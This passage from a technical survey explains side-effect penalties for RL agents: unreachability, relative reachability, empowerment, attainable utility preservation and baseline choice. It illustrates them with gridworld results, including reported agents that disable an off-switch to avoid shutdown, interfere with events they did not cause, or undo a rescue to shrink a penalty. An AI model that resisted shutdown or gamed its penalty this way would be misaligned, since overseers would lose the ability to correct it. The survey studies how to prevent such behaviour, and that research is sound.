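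*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to attempt the task and one to return the environment to its starting condition. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its Q-function gives the probability that a reset will succeed after a given action. If the value for the next action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the agent takes that action. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

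This approach assumes that the agent can return to the start from at least one of the states that earn the maximum reward, which is false for tasks such as making an omelette. It also depends on an environment where mistakes can usually be undone. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested *Leave no Trace* and several later methods while making the environment steadily less reversible, and all of them ended up more and more often in states they could not leave. Agents that were reset externally after each attempt kept learning, and the failures did not occur in a reversible environment with the same layout.

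### Reachability and unreachability

To turn this constraint into a penalty, Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x;y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A path that never arrives contributes 0. R is therefore the value function of an agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching y. If y is three steps away for certain and γ_r is 0.9, R is 0.729. If the best policy reaches y in two steps half the time and otherwise never, R is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405.

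Setting γ_r to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. In a deterministic environment, it is 1 if a path to y exists, however long, and 0 otherwise.

The unreachability penalty applies this to the way back:

d_UR(current; baseline) = 1 − R(current; baseline)

In the undiscounted version, only irreversible changes incur a penalty. In the discounted version, reversible changes do too, in proportion to how long it would take to undo them. If the agent moves a chair and would need three steps to restore the baseline state, the penalty is 0.271 with γ_r at 0.9 and about 0.03 with γ_r at 0.99. (The agent's own position is part of the state, so merely walking three steps away costs the same.)

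### What a way back guarantees

A proof in the appendix to Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gives a good reason to care about the starting state in particular. Suppose that every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and that the agent can certainly return to the starting state in k steps. At worst, it earns nothing on the way back and then collects everything it could have collected from the start, k steps late. The value of its current state is therefore at least γ^k times the value of the starting state. Since no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the most it can have lost is

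(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, a state can be worth at most 100. An agent that can get back to the starting state in 10 steps has lost at most 9.6, while one that needs 100 steps may have lost 63. The bound holds for every reward function in this range, so it covers the true reward even though nobody has written it down. As a share of the starting state's value, the maximum loss is 1 − γ^k, which equals the discounted unreachability penalty if both use the same discount factor.

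The bound concerns what an agent could do in the future, so if designers notice a flaw in the reward and correct it, the agent can still achieve most of what they wanted. The bound does not cover harm that has already happened or ensure that the agent will go back.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent often can't keep the initial state reachable. The task may require an irreversible step, or something irreversible may happen whatever the agent does. R is then 0 and the bound rises to 1/(1 − γ), which holds for any two states and so guarantees nothing.

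### One broken vase or a hundred

The unreachability penalty also becomes uninformative after one irreversible action. R is then 0 and the penalty is at its maximum of 1 regardless of the amount of damage, so an agent that breaks one vase receives the same penalty as one that breaks a hundred. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues make the same complaint about rewarding reversibility, since an agent that breaks an egg and one that sets the kitchen on fire would receive the same reward.

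This matters most when the task requires something irreversible. Suppose an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette and is carrying it to a table, with a vase on the shortest route. The agent already receives the full penalty of β at every step, and breaking the vase can't increase it. Going around the vase takes two more steps. If the episode ends at the table, the agent incurs β twice more by going around, so a larger penalty weight gives it more reason to go through the vase.

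### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues solve this by looking at every state rather than only at the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in the reachability of all states, compared with the baseline state:

d_RR(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. For each state s, the agent compares how easily it could reach s from the baseline with how easily it can reach s now. If s is harder to reach now, the difference counts toward the penalty. Otherwise s adds nothing. Attainable utility penalties, by contrast, often count increases as well as decreases.

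Suppose a room contains n vases that the agent can break but not repair. Ignoring the agent's position, there are 2^n states, one for each combination of whole and broken vases. The agent can reach all of them from a baseline state in which every vase is whole. After breaking m vases, it can reach only the 2^(n−m) states in which those m are broken. With undiscounted reachability, the penalty is therefore 1 − 2^(−m), however many vases the room contains.

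| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The penalty now grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds half as much as the one before. The penalties for breaking ten vases and a hundred differ by less than 0.001, so for large amounts of damage the measure is nearly as insensitive as the one it replaced.

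Damage that the task requires also reduces the penalty for other damage. If the cook has to break three eggs, and eggs count like vases, the penalty is 0.875 before the cook reaches the vase. Breaking the vase then adds only 0.0625, compared with 0.5 if nothing else were broken. The agent still has a reason to go around the vase, which it didn't have under unreachability, but β would have to be eight times as large to make that reason as strong as it would be with no eggs broken.

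Krakovna and colleagues also work through the two-vase case with discounting. The penalty for breaking the first vase is then (1 + γ_r)/4 instead of 1/2. Two of the four states become unreachable, the one in which both vases are whole and the one in which only the second is broken. The state with only the second vase broken was one step away from the baseline, so its reachability had been γ_r rather than 1, and losing it adds slightly less to the penalty. With γ_r at 0.99, the penalty is 0.4975.

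### The Box experiment

The side effects level of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which the 2019 paper calls the Box environment, is a good test because both routes require an irreversible step. The short route traps the box in a corner. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back, but the agent is then on the other side of the box and cannot return to its own starting square. The exact starting state is therefore unreachable on either route, and the unreachability penalty is 1 for both.

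Relative reachability does distinguish between pushing the box into the corner and pushing it to the right. Once the box is in the corner, every state in which it is anywhere else becomes unreachable. Many of those states are still reachable after a push to the right.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. The agent explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. It also estimated reachability from experience, assuming at first that no state could be reached from any other and adding paths as it found them. The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best one.

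The scores are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that the safe route scores 1 and the route that traps the box scores 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did an agent with the unreachability penalty under each of three baselines: the starting state, the state it would have reached by doing nothing throughout, and the state it would have reached by doing nothing on the last step. With relative reachability, the agent scored close to 1 under all three. Attainable utility, the subject of the next section, also did well.

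The researchers chose each weight using the hidden performance score, which already includes the damage to the box. This strengthens the evidence against unreachability, because none of the eight weights worked even with that help. For relative reachability, a suitable weight exists in this level, but a designer without access to the hidden score might not have found it.

Krakovna and colleagues saw a similar failure in their 2020 paper when they rewarded a Q-learning agent for being able to return to its starting state. The agent trapped the box in every episode, just like an agent without the extra reward. In a separate level, where the rewarded agent could walk around a vase without doing anything irreversible, it never broke the vase. The extra reward is therefore enough when the task can be done reversibly.

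Language models also tend to take the short route. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash plan routes through the same level without telling them what was dangerous. Whether they were asked to reason step by step or to reflect on the visible reward after each round, both models still had a median hidden score of 35, the score for trapping the box. When they received a warning after each dangerous step, their median rose to 43, the score for the safe route. Those warnings came from the hidden score, so this method needs a signal from something that already recognizes the danger, while relative reachability does not.

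### What the measure needs and leaves out

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires an estimate for every pair of states, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. A room with 50 squares and ten vases has 51,200 states and about 2.6 billion pairs. The 2019 implementation also used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds.

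They suggest measuring reachability for a set of representative states instead, and having the agent learn a policy for reaching each one. The agent can then detect only losses that affect those states. If the vase is broken in all of them, breaking it isn't penalized. But if the vase is whole in half of all possible states, ten randomly chosen states will include at least one with a whole vase about 99.9% of the time. Ten states could therefore be enough to notice the breakage, though not to measure it accurately.

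In large environments, the agent may also never return to exactly the same state, although it can reach one that differs only trivially. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a version that gives partial credit for similar states. If the closest state to s that the agent can reach and stay in is at distance δ from s, the undiscounted reachability of s is e^(−δ), or about 0.37 when δ is 1. Somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between states, so the result again depends on how the designer describes them.

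The formula also gives every state equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish desirable states from others, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as protecting the ability to reach desirable states. An action that makes one state in a thousand unreachable incurs a penalty of at most 0.001, even if that state is the only one with any true reward. The measure therefore lacks the worst-case guarantee that comes with keeping the starting state easily reachable.

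Equal weights also give some objects more importance than others just because they can be in more places. Suppose a room contains a fixed vase, which is either whole or broken, and a pen that can lie in any of 99 places or be lost down a drain. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable. Losing the pen makes 99% of them unreachable, because the agent can no longer put it in any of the 99 places, so the pen counts for about twice as much as the vase.

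Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting each state in the sum by w_s and learning the weights from human feedback. The vase could then count for more than the pen. But the method would depend more on human preferences, because people would have to tell the agent which states matter, even if that is easier than listing every harm.

Reachability also ignores the reward an agent would lose on the way to a state. Discounting accounts only for the time it takes to get there, so a state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step incurs a huge negative reward. The researchers suggest adding a term for lost reward to the reachability function, but leave this to future work.

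### Why lost empowerment is not enough

Empowerment, an older concept, also measures how much an agent can do from a state, but it needs only one number per state rather than one per pair of states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a general measure so that designers would not have to write a new utility function for every case. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its sensors, which is the most information that the agent's choice of actions could carry about what it will observe afterwards.

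*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes that in a discrete, deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. Extra actions that lead to the same outcome don't increase it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Its empowerment is ln 2, the same as if it had only one action for each state.

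An agent that maximizes empowerment moves toward states from which it can reach the most future states, according to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). It would avoid breaking vases, because breaking one reduces its options. But it would also have a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions. Minimizing empowerment doesn't work either. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent's power over its environment differs from its effect on it, and that penalizing that power can create perverse incentives.

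A more promising idea is to penalize the agent only for having less empowerment than it would have in the baseline state. But empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If an action makes one state unreachable and another reachable, empowerment stays the same and the agent receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, so the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The agent has saved the sushi and destroyed the vase, but its empowerment could be the same as if it had done neither.

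The room with two vases shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the second vase would have been broken if the agent had done nothing, but the agent saves it and breaks the first one instead. In either case the agent can reach two states, the present one and the one in which both vases are broken, so its empowerment is ln 2 and the loss of empowerment is zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because the state in which only the second vase is broken is reachable from the baseline but not from the current state. The agent has gained access to the state in which only the first vase is broken, but this gain doesn't cancel the loss, because the formula replaces every negative difference with zero before adding the differences.

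## Penalizing changes in attainable utility

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, even states nobody would want to reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues instead measure what an agent can still do by the reward it could earn. The attainable utility of a state is the most reward the agent could collect from there under a given reward function. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes actions that change how much reward the agent could collect under a set of auxiliary reward functions, which measure side effects and are not part of the task.

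### Specification as a repeated game

The method starts from the repeated game mentioned in the first section, in which designers correct the reward function after each round. The measure that matters is the agent's total regret, the true reward it misses out on across all rounds. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in the first round adds little to the regret, because it can go to the right place in the second. Wrecking a machine can add much more, because the loss carries over into every later round.

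The agent should therefore stay able to optimize the corrected reward, although it doesn't know what the correction will be. Turner and colleagues propose that it preserve its ability to pursue many goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the right one. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and breaking a machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner said the aim is an agent that can be basically unaware of the true goal and still do well when it eventually has to pursue it.

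Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work out the best way to play a simple version of this game. At every step, there is a fixed probability p that the designers tell the agent the true reward function. Before that, the agent knows only which reward functions are plausible. Its best policy until then is to act as if each state s were worth

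(1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average attainable utility of s)

where both averages run over the plausible reward functions, and the agent discounts later steps by (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

Suppose that breaking a vase raises the average reward per step from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the average attainable utility from 90 to 60. If p is 0.01, each step is worth 1.40 with the vase whole and 1.19 with it broken, so the agent leaves it alone. If p is 0.001, the agent expects to wait a thousand steps for a correction and has less reason to prepare for one. The values are then 0.59 and 0.66, so the agent breaks the vase.

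AUP makes a similar tradeoff, with the specified reward in place of the average reward and a penalty in place of the second term. But the resemblance is loose, and Turner and colleagues say they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game.

### The penalty and its scale

Each auxiliary reward function R_i has its own Q-function Q_i, which gives the most the agent could expect to collect under R_i after a given action. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

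Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)|

For each auxiliary reward function, the agent compares acting with doing nothing for one step. It then adds up the differences, ignoring their signs.

The total depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying all of them by ten makes the penalty ten times as large, although the same actions remain best. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by everything the agent could collect after doing nothing:

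Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s,no-op)

The agent's reward for the step becomes

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a)/Scale(s)

where R is the specified reward and λ is the penalty weight. They suggest reading λ, loosely, as how badly the designer thinks R might be misspecified.

In an invented example with three auxiliary reward functions, a robot that does nothing can still collect 10, 8 and 6 under them. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it can collect 10, 2 and 5. The differences of 0, 6 and 1 add up to 7. The values for doing nothing add up to 24, so the scaled penalty is 7/24, or about 0.29. With λ at 0.67, pushing the crate reduces the robot's reward for that step by 0.195.

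Dividing by the no-op total corrects for multiplying the auxiliary rewards, but not for adding a constant to them. In a task that never ends, adding 0.08 to every auxiliary reward doesn't change which policies are best, but with a discount factor of 0.996 it adds 0.08/0.004 = 20 to every Q-value. The differences in the example still add up to 7, but the no-op values now add up to 84, so the scaled penalty drops from 0.29 to 0.083. Turner and colleagues mention dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, and they prove that neither multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a positive number nor adding a constant then changes the result. Their experiments used the no-op total.

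The scaling also penalizes the agent for ending an episode. Once the episode is over, the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward, so all its auxiliary Q-values are zero. The penalty for the last step, before scaling, then equals the scale, and the agent loses the full λ. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal is left with 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. If λ is above 1, it never finishes the task.

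### Learning the auxiliary values

The agent can learn the auxiliary Q-functions while it learns the task. Suppose it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For each auxiliary reward function, it computes a target:

R_i(s,a) + γ · max Q_i(s′,a′)

The target is the auxiliary reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in s′. The agent moves its estimate of Q_i(s,a) a fraction α of the way toward the target, where α is the learning rate. It then updates the Q-function that guides its behavior the same way, with R_AUP as the reward. With 30 auxiliary reward functions, the agent updates 31 Q-functions at each step.

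R_AUP depends on auxiliary Q-values that the agent is still learning, so the reward for the same action changes during training. Turner and colleagues prove that both the reward and its Q-function converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions for Q-learning, such as trying every action often enough.

### Why random auxiliary rewards can work

In the gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary reward functions, which gave each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These functions contained no information about crates, people or what anybody wanted. Preserving attainable utility under them can protect the true reward only if attainable utilities are correlated, so that an action that lowers one tends to lower many others. Everyday experience suggests that they often are. For example, somebody who goes hiking gets further from the airport and also from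 most other places they might need to be.

Suppose an agent can reach 100 states and stay in any of them, and an irreversible action puts half of them out of reach. If γ is close to 1, the agent's attainable utility under a random reward function depends mainly on the best state it can reach. That state is among the lost ones half the time, so the action lowers attainable utility for a single random reward function with a probability of about 1/2. With five random functions, the probability that it lowers attainable utility for at least one is about 31/32, or 97%.

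But the attainable utility for each function changes little. The highest of 100 random rewards averages 0.990 and the highest of 50 averages 0.980, so losing access to half of the states lowers attainable utility by only about 1%. Random rewards are therefore better for detecting a loss than for measuring its severity.

The calculation also helps to explain why the discount factor matters. Walking one step toward or away from the best state changes attainable utility by roughly 1 − γ compared with standing still. That is 0.4% if γ is 0.996 and 10% if γ is 0.9, which would far exceed the 1% from the irreversible loss. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors led to large penalties for ordinary movement. In the crate level, performance was best when γ was about 0.996. It got worse as γ approached 1, because the agent then needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-functions.

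They also varied the number of auxiliary reward functions and found that five random ones were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. If attainable utilities were unrelated, an agent should need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble an instruction to avoid side effects. In a later paper, Turner and colleagues needed only one auxiliary function in SafeLife, a much larger environment, although they did not draw it uniformly over states.

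This is indirect evidence that attainable utilities are correlated, because the researchers observed the agents' behavior but did not measure the correlations. The gridworlds also make side effects easy to detect. Each level has only a few objects and one side effect, so a random reward function over its states almost certainly depends on the object at risk. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) still says he suspects the correlation exists.

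The 2022 paper on the specification game contains a more direct test. Turner and colleagues let an AUP agent act for 10 steps, then calculated how much reward it could collect if it were given a new reward function and acted optimally from then on. They did this for 1,000 random reward functions the agent had never encountered, and compared the totals with those of an agent trained without a penalty.

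In the crate level, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the new functions, and its average advantage over all of them was 15.59. (No total can exceed 250, since rewards are at most 1 and γ was 0.996.) In a level where the agent has to avoid bumping into a person, it did better on only 49%, with an average advantage of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. The researchers don't know why the two levels differ. The AUP agent did avoid the person, so an agent can avoid a particular harm without being noticeably better prepared for a random new goal. The two are therefore less closely linked than one would expect from the argument from correlation.

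They also scored both agents on a reward function that favors reaching the goal and penalizes the side effect, and on its exact opposite. On the first, the AUP agent was ahead by 472 points in the crate level and 495 in the other level. On the opposite function, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points. The AUP agent could therefore have done nearly as well as the other agent even if the designers had got the sign of the reward wrong.

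### Results in five gridworlds

The main experiments in the 2019 paper used five levels:

- **Options:** the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, as in the Box environment.
- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth between the agent and its goal.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two time steps unless the agent disables an off-switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and should not put the vase back afterwards.
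- **Interference:** a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not stop it.

The agent received 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect that the level tests for, Turner and colleagues deducted 2 from a performance score that the agent never observed. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal before the shutdown, so the best it can do is leave the switch alone and score 0.

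They tested two forms of AUP with 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The model-free version learned by trial and error, acting at random for 4,000 episodes and then taking a random action 20% of the time for another 2,000. The full version used the auxiliary Q-values the model-free agent had learned, but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. They also ran relative reachability, an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty, and a version of AUP that penalizes only decreases in attainable utility.

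| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Model-free AUP | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Decrease-only AUP | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |

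The agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person, because both were on the direct route. The last two levels test whether a penalty creates bad incentives. The agent without a penalty passed them because nothing in its reward made it put the vase back or stop the pallet.

Model-free AUP fails Correction because it looks only one no-op ahead, which is too short to capture the full effect of a two-step shutdown. It leaves the switch alone only if λ is above 1, but then it also does not reach the goal in the other levels, so raising λ is not a useful way to pass.

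Decrease-only AUP differs from full AUP only in ignoring increases, so that must be why it fails in Correction. Relative reachability also counted only decreases, but it had a different baseline and a penalty weight of 0.2 instead of 0.67. Turner and colleagues attribute its failure in Offset to the baseline, and note that Krakovna and colleagues had reported success in that level with undiscounted reachability. The table therefore doesn't establish that measuring attainable utility is better than measuring reachability.

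### Should the agent pay for becoming more capable?

Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases because the designers have to be able to correct the agent, even if nobody minds it becoming better able to optimize the true reward. Suppose a factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. After a shutdown it couldn't collect any reward, so its auxiliary values would be zero. Hiding would keep them high, which is an increase compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero whatever its weight.

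Using absolute differences penalizes the robot for avoiding the shutdown. It would also penalize the robot for switching itself off when nobody else was about to, because its auxiliary values would then be lower than if it had done nothing. The researchers wanted an agent that accepts shutdown and has no incentive to cause it.

Krakovna and colleagues repeated the off-switch test in the 2019 version of their paper, comparing the current state with the one that would hold if the agent had done nothing since the start. Both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, but not when it used absolute differences. So two groups, using separate implementations, found that decrease-only penalties fail this test. When the baseline was the starting state, however, none of Krakovna's agents disabled the switch, but Turner's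 did.

The result depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in another level, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. If the agent can still collect auxiliary reward while stuck, avoiding the interruption may not greatly increase the reward it can attain.

They object that absolute differences can hinder the agent from making desirable changes. Suppose the robot in the earlier example repairs a machine instead of pushing the crate, and its auxiliary values change from 10, 8 and 6 to 10, 14 and 7. The differences again add up to 7, so the penalty for the repair is 0.195, the same as for the damage. If only decreases were penalized, the penalty for the repair would be zero.

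A conveyor belt test in the same paper shows this effect. The agent's task is to take a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. With undiscounted relative reachability, a decrease-only penalty on this rescue is zero, since the agent can always put the vase back. Using absolute differences penalizes the rescue, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that it would otherwise have lost. When Krakovna and colleagues compared this agent with one that had done nothing since the start, the penalty continued after the rescue, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A different baseline removes that incentive, but the agent is still penalized once for the rescue its designers asked for.

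The formal version of the specification game doesn't settle whether to penalize gains in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues show that its solution can also take the form of a reward minus a penalty, where the penalty is the average attainable utility under some comparison policy minus the agent's own. This penalty doesn't use an absolute value, so an agent that gains attainable utility receives a bonus. But the main reason for penalizing gains is to keep the agent from avoiding correction, and the agent can't avoid it in this game because the designers reveal the true reward at a random time that it can't influence. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might increase its own abilities by stopping them from correcting it.

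They also removed the absolute value signs from AUP itself and retrained the agent in Options and Damage, neither of which contains an off-switch. Under the formula as written in the paper, this agent is penalized for gains and rewarded for losses, yet it learned the same policies as the AUP agent. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AUP works by discouraging losses, and they don't explain it. They describe choosing between signed, decrease-only and absolute differences as still "more of an art than a science".

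Another option is to protect the off-switch separately. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five utility functions, weighted so that the more important ones take priority. From most to least important, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact term is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything. It compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action and averages the absolute changes in the expected values of certain auxiliary utilities. Designers may include a working off-switch among those utilities, but Nayebi doesn't rely on this because a higher-ranking term already covers the switch.

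### One formula for both measures

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility belong to the same family, which they call value-difference measures:

d(current; baseline) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

Here x runs over things that could be valuable, V_x is how much of x the agent can get from a state, w_x is a weight, and f determines how each difference counts.

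| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | every state | every auxiliary reward function |
| V_x | how easily the agent can reach the state | the most reward it could collect |
| w_x | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| f(d) | max(d, 0), decreases only | \|d\|, all changes |

The last row is independent of the others. Designers can penalize absolute differences in reachability or only decreases in attainable utility, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both. The dispute over whether to penalize gains is therefore about f, not which of the two quantities to measure.

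Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of their method. The formulas coincide only if there is one auxiliary reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The agent must also be able to collect that reward at most once per episode. For example, if a state is three steps away and γ is 0.9, its reachability is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent can stay there and collect the reward at every step, the total is 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 + … = 7.29. Turner and colleagues kept the Q-values between 0 and 1 in their experiments to imitate reachability. The function f must also count only decreases, which it does not do in the standard form of AUP.

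Because the two measures are closely related, Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their levels if it used absolute differences and compared each action with a no-op. In his thesis, Turner states without qualification that it would pass, citing the same experiments. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues support most of this. With those two choices, relative reachability did well in their box, vase and sushi environments, which resemble Options, Offset and Interference. They did not test the combination in the off-switch level because it violated their implementation's assumption that the environment is deterministic.

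If the expectation is right, the remaining advantages of attainable utility are practical. In the room with 51,200 states from the previous section, relative reachability needs values for about 2.6 billion pairs of states, while thirty auxiliary Q-functions with five actions need about 7.7 million values in total.

Designers can also choose auxiliary reward functions that are relevant to the job. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-functions it learns. If the designers later gave it a more ambitious task, it would be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without a separate rule for each kind of damage. They did not test this, and their gridworld experiments used only random auxiliary reward functions.

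## Choosing the state the agent is compared with

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure how far the current state is from a baseline state, which the designer has to choose. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues separated this decision from the choice of deviation measure and tested the combinations in small gridworlds. Unreachability failed in the box level under every baseline, so the measure was at fault there. Other bad behavior depends mainly on the baseline. An agent may interfere with events it did not cause, even though its task gives it no reason to, or it may offset, meaning it undoes its own earlier effects to return to the baseline.

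### The starting state

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent is deployed. Safe exploration methods that preserve a way back to the start already use it, and it works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause. Turner and colleagues mention the moving hands of a clock, which take the room further from its starting state whatever the agent does.

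The Sushi level, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, tests whether an agent will act on this. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode, and moving doesn't reduce its reward. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way. The specified reward is therefore the same for both routes, so any difference in the penalty determines which one the agent takes.

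In this level, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt when they used the starting-state baseline. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. This was worse than an agent with no penalty, which scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time.

An invented example shows why. Ignoring the agent's position, suppose the dish can be on any of three belt squares, on any of six other squares, or in the person's stomach. All ten states are reachable at the start. Once the person has eaten, the other nine are unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.9. If the agent takes the dish off the belt and can't put it back, only the three belt squares and the eaten state become unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4, which is lower than the penalty for letting the person eat.

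Plain unreachability did not cause interference, but only because the agent can't return to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum of 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that this amounts to the same penalty for every step, so the agent just heads for the goal. If taking the dish off the belt had kept the starting state reachable, the penalty would have given the agent a reason to take it.

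Turner and colleagues found the same problem with a different implementation. They changed only the baseline of their attainable utility agent. In the level where a pallet is moving toward a person, the agent with the starting-state baseline made an extra effort to stop the pallet.

### Doing nothing since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the Sushi level, the person would eat the dish even if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. With this baseline, the agent came close to the best possible score on that level under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

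This baseline causes trouble in the other conveyor-belt level, where the agent has to save a vase from breaking at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for saving the vase, an episode lasts 20 steps, and moving again carries no negative reward.

Suppose the vase would have broken on step 4 if the agent had done nothing. Let the deviation be 0.5 whenever the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, let β be 1, and ignore discounting. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone incurs a penalty of 0.5 on each step from 4 to 20, a total of 8.5, which reduces its reward of 50 to 41.5. An agent that saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks on step 8 incurs the penalty on only four steps and ends up with 48. A smaller β narrows the gap but never reverses it, because the agent has already received the 50 and the specified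 reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase afterwards.

The trained agents did exactly this under most versions of the penalty:

| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Undiscounted | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | keeps the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, decreases only | keeps the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, all changes | puts it back | puts it back |
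| Attainable utility, decreases only | not tested | puts it back some of the time |
| Attainable utility, all changes | not tested | puts it back |

In the two undiscounted exceptions, the penalty for the rescue is zero because the agent can always put the vase back, so there is nothing to offset. With discounting, the time it would take to break the vase counts as a loss. If that takes four steps and γ_r is 0.99, the unreachability penalty is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.039, at every step. This is tiny, but breaking the vase is free, so it is enough. (Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to an agent that had probably not finished learning.)

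A penalty that counts only losses and uses no discounting is therefore one way to keep the inaction baseline without offsetting, but it ignores every reversible change.

Turner and colleagues' results also suggest that the baseline is the cause. When they switched full AUP to the inaction baseline and changed nothing else, it failed Offset, which uses the same conveyor belt, but still passed their other four levels. Relative reachability had failed Offset with the same baseline and a discount factor of 0.996, as expected from the table.

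In both groups' experiments, agents with the starting-state baseline did not let the vase on the belt break. The vase is whole in the starting state, so keeping it whole lowers the penalty. The same incentive made the agent take away the sushi. It does no harm here only because the task happens to be preventing what the belt would otherwise do.

### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. The agent compares its current state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing instead of taking its last action. Its earlier actions are the same in both cases, so the comparison leaves out their effects.

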